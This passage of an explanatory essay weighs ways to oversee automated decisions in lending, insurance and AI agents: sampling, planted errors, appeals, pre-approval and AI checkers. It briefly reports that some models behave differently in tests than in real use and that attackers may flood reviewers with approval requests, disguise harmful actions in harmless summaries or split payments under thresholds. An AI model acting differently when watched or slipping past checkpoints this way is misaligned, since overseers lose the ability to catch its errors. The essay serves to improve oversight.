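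The reviewers' time still has to come from somewhere. If the bank sets aside 300 of its 1,000 careful reviews for a random sample of the files it didn't select, the week looks like this, assuming that the errors are spread evenly through the selected files:

| How five reviewers spend the week | Errors corrected, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 72 seconds on every file | 10 |
| 12 minutes on 1,000 random files | 6 |
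| 12 minutes on 1,000 selected files that hold 60 errors | 36 |
| 12 minutes on 700 selected and 300 random files | About 26 |

The sample costs about ten corrections a week, so the bank might take one every month or two instead.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. If 2 percent of applicants are recent immigrants and the software gets a fifth of their cases wrong, they account for 40 of the 100 errors but only about six of 300 sampled files, so the bank would have to sample them separately. Very rare errors are also hard to measure. To show that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is wrong, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 files and find no errors, which would occupy all five of them for 30 weeks. The software may change during that time. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that members of this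 panel of finance and technology specialists discussed how little control firms have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice.

A clean sample also means little if the reviewers weren't paying attention. Airport X-ray systems can add the image of a gun or knife to the scan of a harmless bag and record whether the screener reacts. A bank can similarly plant errors in its loan files. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent. Even 20 planted errors would usually be enough to tell her apart from a colleague who catches 10 percent, since she would find about 12 and the colleague about two.

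The catch rate can then be used to correct the error rate estimated from the sample. If reviewers catch only 60 percent of errors, finding none in 300 files shows that the error rate is below about 1.7 percent instead of 1 percent.

Planted errors also give reviewers feedback, which they seldom get on wrongful refusals. A weekly summary may be better than a result after each file, because Caruso and colleagues linked immediate feedback to a stronger tendency to miss rare targets.

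Planting errors tests reviewers only on the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant. If the bank plants only mistyped incomes and never debts that belong to someone else, its reviewers will look much better than they are. They may also learn to recognize the planted errors.

The Financial Stability Board suggests a simpler sign of trouble: a reviewer who consistently approves an AI agent's recommendations without changing anything. This pattern is worth investigating, but it has the usual weakness of override rates. Mitchell and colleagues want to help reviewers directly, with deliberate pauses in the software at important points, training in recognizing fatigue, and rotation between tasks. Planting errors would be a good way to test whether any of these measures improves the catch rate.

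### Waiting for someone to ask

Review on request takes reviewers little effort because the people affected pick out the decisions to check. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests and fully or partly denied 4.1 million. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, or roughly 470,000, and insurers reversed 80.7 percent of those at least in part. By comparison, only one file in 100 at the loan desk contains an error. KFF notes that insurers use AI in reviewing requests, but the figures don't separate those decisions from others.

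Appeals probably miss many denials that would be reversed. About 3.6 million denials were never appealed. If just over one in ten of those would have been reversed, appeals missed more reversible denials than they corrected.

The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, and insurers still reversed more than 80 percent of the appealed denials every year. If the additional appeals had been much weaker, the reversal rate should have fallen. This suggests that people weren't appealing only the strongest cases, and that many of the denials they didn't appeal may also have been wrong. The evidence is only suggestive, because the denials themselves may have changed over those years.

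A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. As KFF points out, the original request may have lacked paperwork that the doctor supplied later. Either way, the patient may have waited longer for treatment.

The 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), Medicare Advantage plans denied 12 percent of standard requests and reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2024, which include urgent requests and smaller insurers. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so a plan that reports no reversals may have received no appeals.

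The same data suggest that it matters who checks the person handling the appeal. Medicaid plans, which cover people with low incomes, reversed 47 percent of appealed denials, and plans on the federal insurance marketplace reversed 43 percent. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, but the other two kinds of plan have no such rule. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this automatic review encourages Medicare Advantage plans to look more closely at the first appeal. The plans differ in other ways too, but a bank could copy the idea by sending every refusal it upholds to someone outside the lending department.

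Loan applicants would probably benefit less from a right to appeal than patients do. A patient often has a doctor who knows the case and can file the appeal. A loan applicant usually has no such help, and a rejected job candidate may not know that anything went wrong. People also rarely appeal an approval, even though a loan they can't repay may harm them more than a refusal. Colorado's right to human review will have much the same gaps.

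Insurers could instead review every denial a second time without waiting for an appeal. At 12 minutes each, reviewing 4.1 million denials would take 820,000 hours, the work of about 410 full-time reviewers. Reviewing all 52.8 million decisions would take about 5,300 reviewers. But a second reviewer who sees only the same file might agree with the first, whereas an appeal can bring new evidence.

### Proving that a system works before using it

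Under Green's proposal, called institutional oversight, a government agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in a high-stakes decision before using it there. The agency would need evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that any planned human check is effective. It would publish this justification and could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved it. Green thinks an agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or can't be trusted, even with a person checking.

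This kind of oversight takes about the same amount of work whether the system makes 500 decisions or half a million. A small trial would also be enough to stop the worst systems. Michigan's unemployment software was wrong in 93 percent of its fraud accusations, so checking 20 of them would probably have turned up 18 or 19 false ones.

Small problems are harder to find in advance. A short trial can't show how attentive reviewers will be after a year of approving files, so an agency would still need to sample decisions and plant errors later. Approval could also become a formality, because an agency that wants a system has a reason to write a favorable justification, just as a Canadian department has a reason to give its own system a low score. Green's proposal would work much better if someone outside the agency tested the evidence.

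### Taking people out of the decision

Green would keep software out of a decision until someone shows that it helps. Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, worries more about requiring human involvement. In *Automation Rights* (2024), she finds it puzzling that laws insist on a human most strongly where the stakes are highest, even in fields where automation does better than people. She proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms human decision-makers. In some circumstances, she would have the law prohibit human intervention.

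Her main complaint is that debates treat AI's failures in isolation. She would compare the machine with the person it replaces, starting with how well each does the job now and how many people each can serve. She would also compare how easy their decisions are to understand, how easily others can detect their failures, how much each is likely to improve, and who is liable.

Aviation is one of her examples. International rules let airliners fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying, so pilots give up the controls where the margin is smallest. They stay in the cockpit, though, which makes this closer to a human on the loop than to no human at all. Checking whether a plane is at the right altitude is also much easier than checking whether a loan refusal was right.

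The car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues partly supports Lobel. But its results measure what the lender cares about and don't show how many creditworthy applicants either method turned away. Applicants may also want someone to listen to their explanation, which isn't on Lobel's list.

Green and Lobel would both settle the question with evidence, but they disagree about what to do when there isn't any. Green would have the agency wait. Lobel replies that waiting also does harm, because a flawed human process continues. The better default depends on how bad the existing process is and how easily people can undo the software's mistakes. Lobel's approach seems sensible for sorting incomplete forms, as long as people can easily resubmit them. For fraud accusations that lead to garnished wages, Michigan's record is a strong argument for waiting.

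As a system does more, its operators also lose skill and awareness, so they are least prepared when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues cite her. The loan desk would have too few reviewers as well. If a bad sample led the bank to switch off its software, the five reviewers could properly handle only 1,000 of the week's 10,000 applications.

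### Software that checks software

An automated checker can examine every decision, and Anthropic's checker stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. A bank could run a checker over all 10,000 loan files and give its reviewers the 1,000 that look worst.

The errors a checker can find depend on its data. If it uses the same credit records as the lending software, it will probably also accept a stranger's debts that were mistakenly listed under the applicant's name. A simpler program that compares those records with the applicant's bank statements might catch the error. The Financial Stability Board similarly considers comparing AI systems most helpful when the second system uses different data or methods.

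The Financial Stability Board accepts that AI may sometimes have to monitor AI, for instance by raising alerts to which people respond. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* emphasizes this part of the Board's report. The Board adds that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. That could turn a bank manager into a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

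Someone also has to check any AI that does the checking. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI. The developers' staff may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Planted errors help test an AI checker, and testing is faster than with people because a bank can run thousands of errors through a program overnight.

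### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

In 2026, financial officials openly questioned human approval of each AI decision. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered it more important to retain overall accountability. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, spoke about AI agents that trade in markets or shop for consumers. She said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed.

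The Bank's AI panel had similar doubts, though its members don't speak for the Bank. In February some of them thought that keeping a human in the loop would become harder as firms moved agents from back offices into markets. One suggested monitoring a system's components in real time, because errors in its outputs might become difficult to detect. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a suggestion to make more use of wargaming, in which a firm simulates bad outcomes to see how its systems respond. Wargaming can reveal a dangerous weakness before it causes harm, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary applicants get the wrong answer each week.

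Stopping the whole system is another option, but it has its own dangers. Panel members gave the example of a kill switch that shuts down a faulty system but also blocks payments across the financial system.

These judgments come from officials and practitioners and mostly concern agents that act within seconds, so they are weaker grounds for giving up human review of loans, where an applicant can wait a day. The Financial Stability Board still lists human approval of every decision as suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives health insurance claims as an example. The Cigna case shows that the quality of such approval depends on how much time the insurer allows for it. The Board's definition of meaningful oversight is more useful. It requires people to have the "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The Board also suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their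 oversight decisions. That would address the clerk's problem that agreeing is easier, although the report only lists optional practices.

### Letting software earn more freedom

In the *Singapore Consensus* companion report on AI agents, Bengio and colleagues accept that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. They recommend requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. People can check other work in batches, monitor the system as it runs, or use AI to help them. Users can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

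OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks the user to confirm actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Its design limits review to selected actions. Research by Anthropic found that experienced users let an agent act without approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. This suggests that people change how they oversee an agent rather than stop overseeing it, though the number of interruptions doesn't show how many bad actions they prevented.

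A good record is weaker evidence than it looks. As with the bank's sample, an agent that completes 300 tasks without a failure may still fail almost 1 percent of the time. If its owner then lets it do 1,000 similar tasks a day unsupervised, it could fail almost ten times a day. It could do worse on harder tasks, and Breeden notes evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

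An attacker can also exploit the checkpoints. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers out with approval requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. Fixed thresholds have a similar weakness. If a payment agent needs approval above €1,000, a thief who controls it can make ten payments of €900 without approval, unless the system also limits the total.

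Making actions reversible reduces the need to approve them beforehand. The companion report describes a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions so that people can undo them together. This works for edited files and draft documents, but not for a sent email or a demolished building. People still have to approve irreversible actions in advance, and they can do that carefully only if there aren't too many to review.
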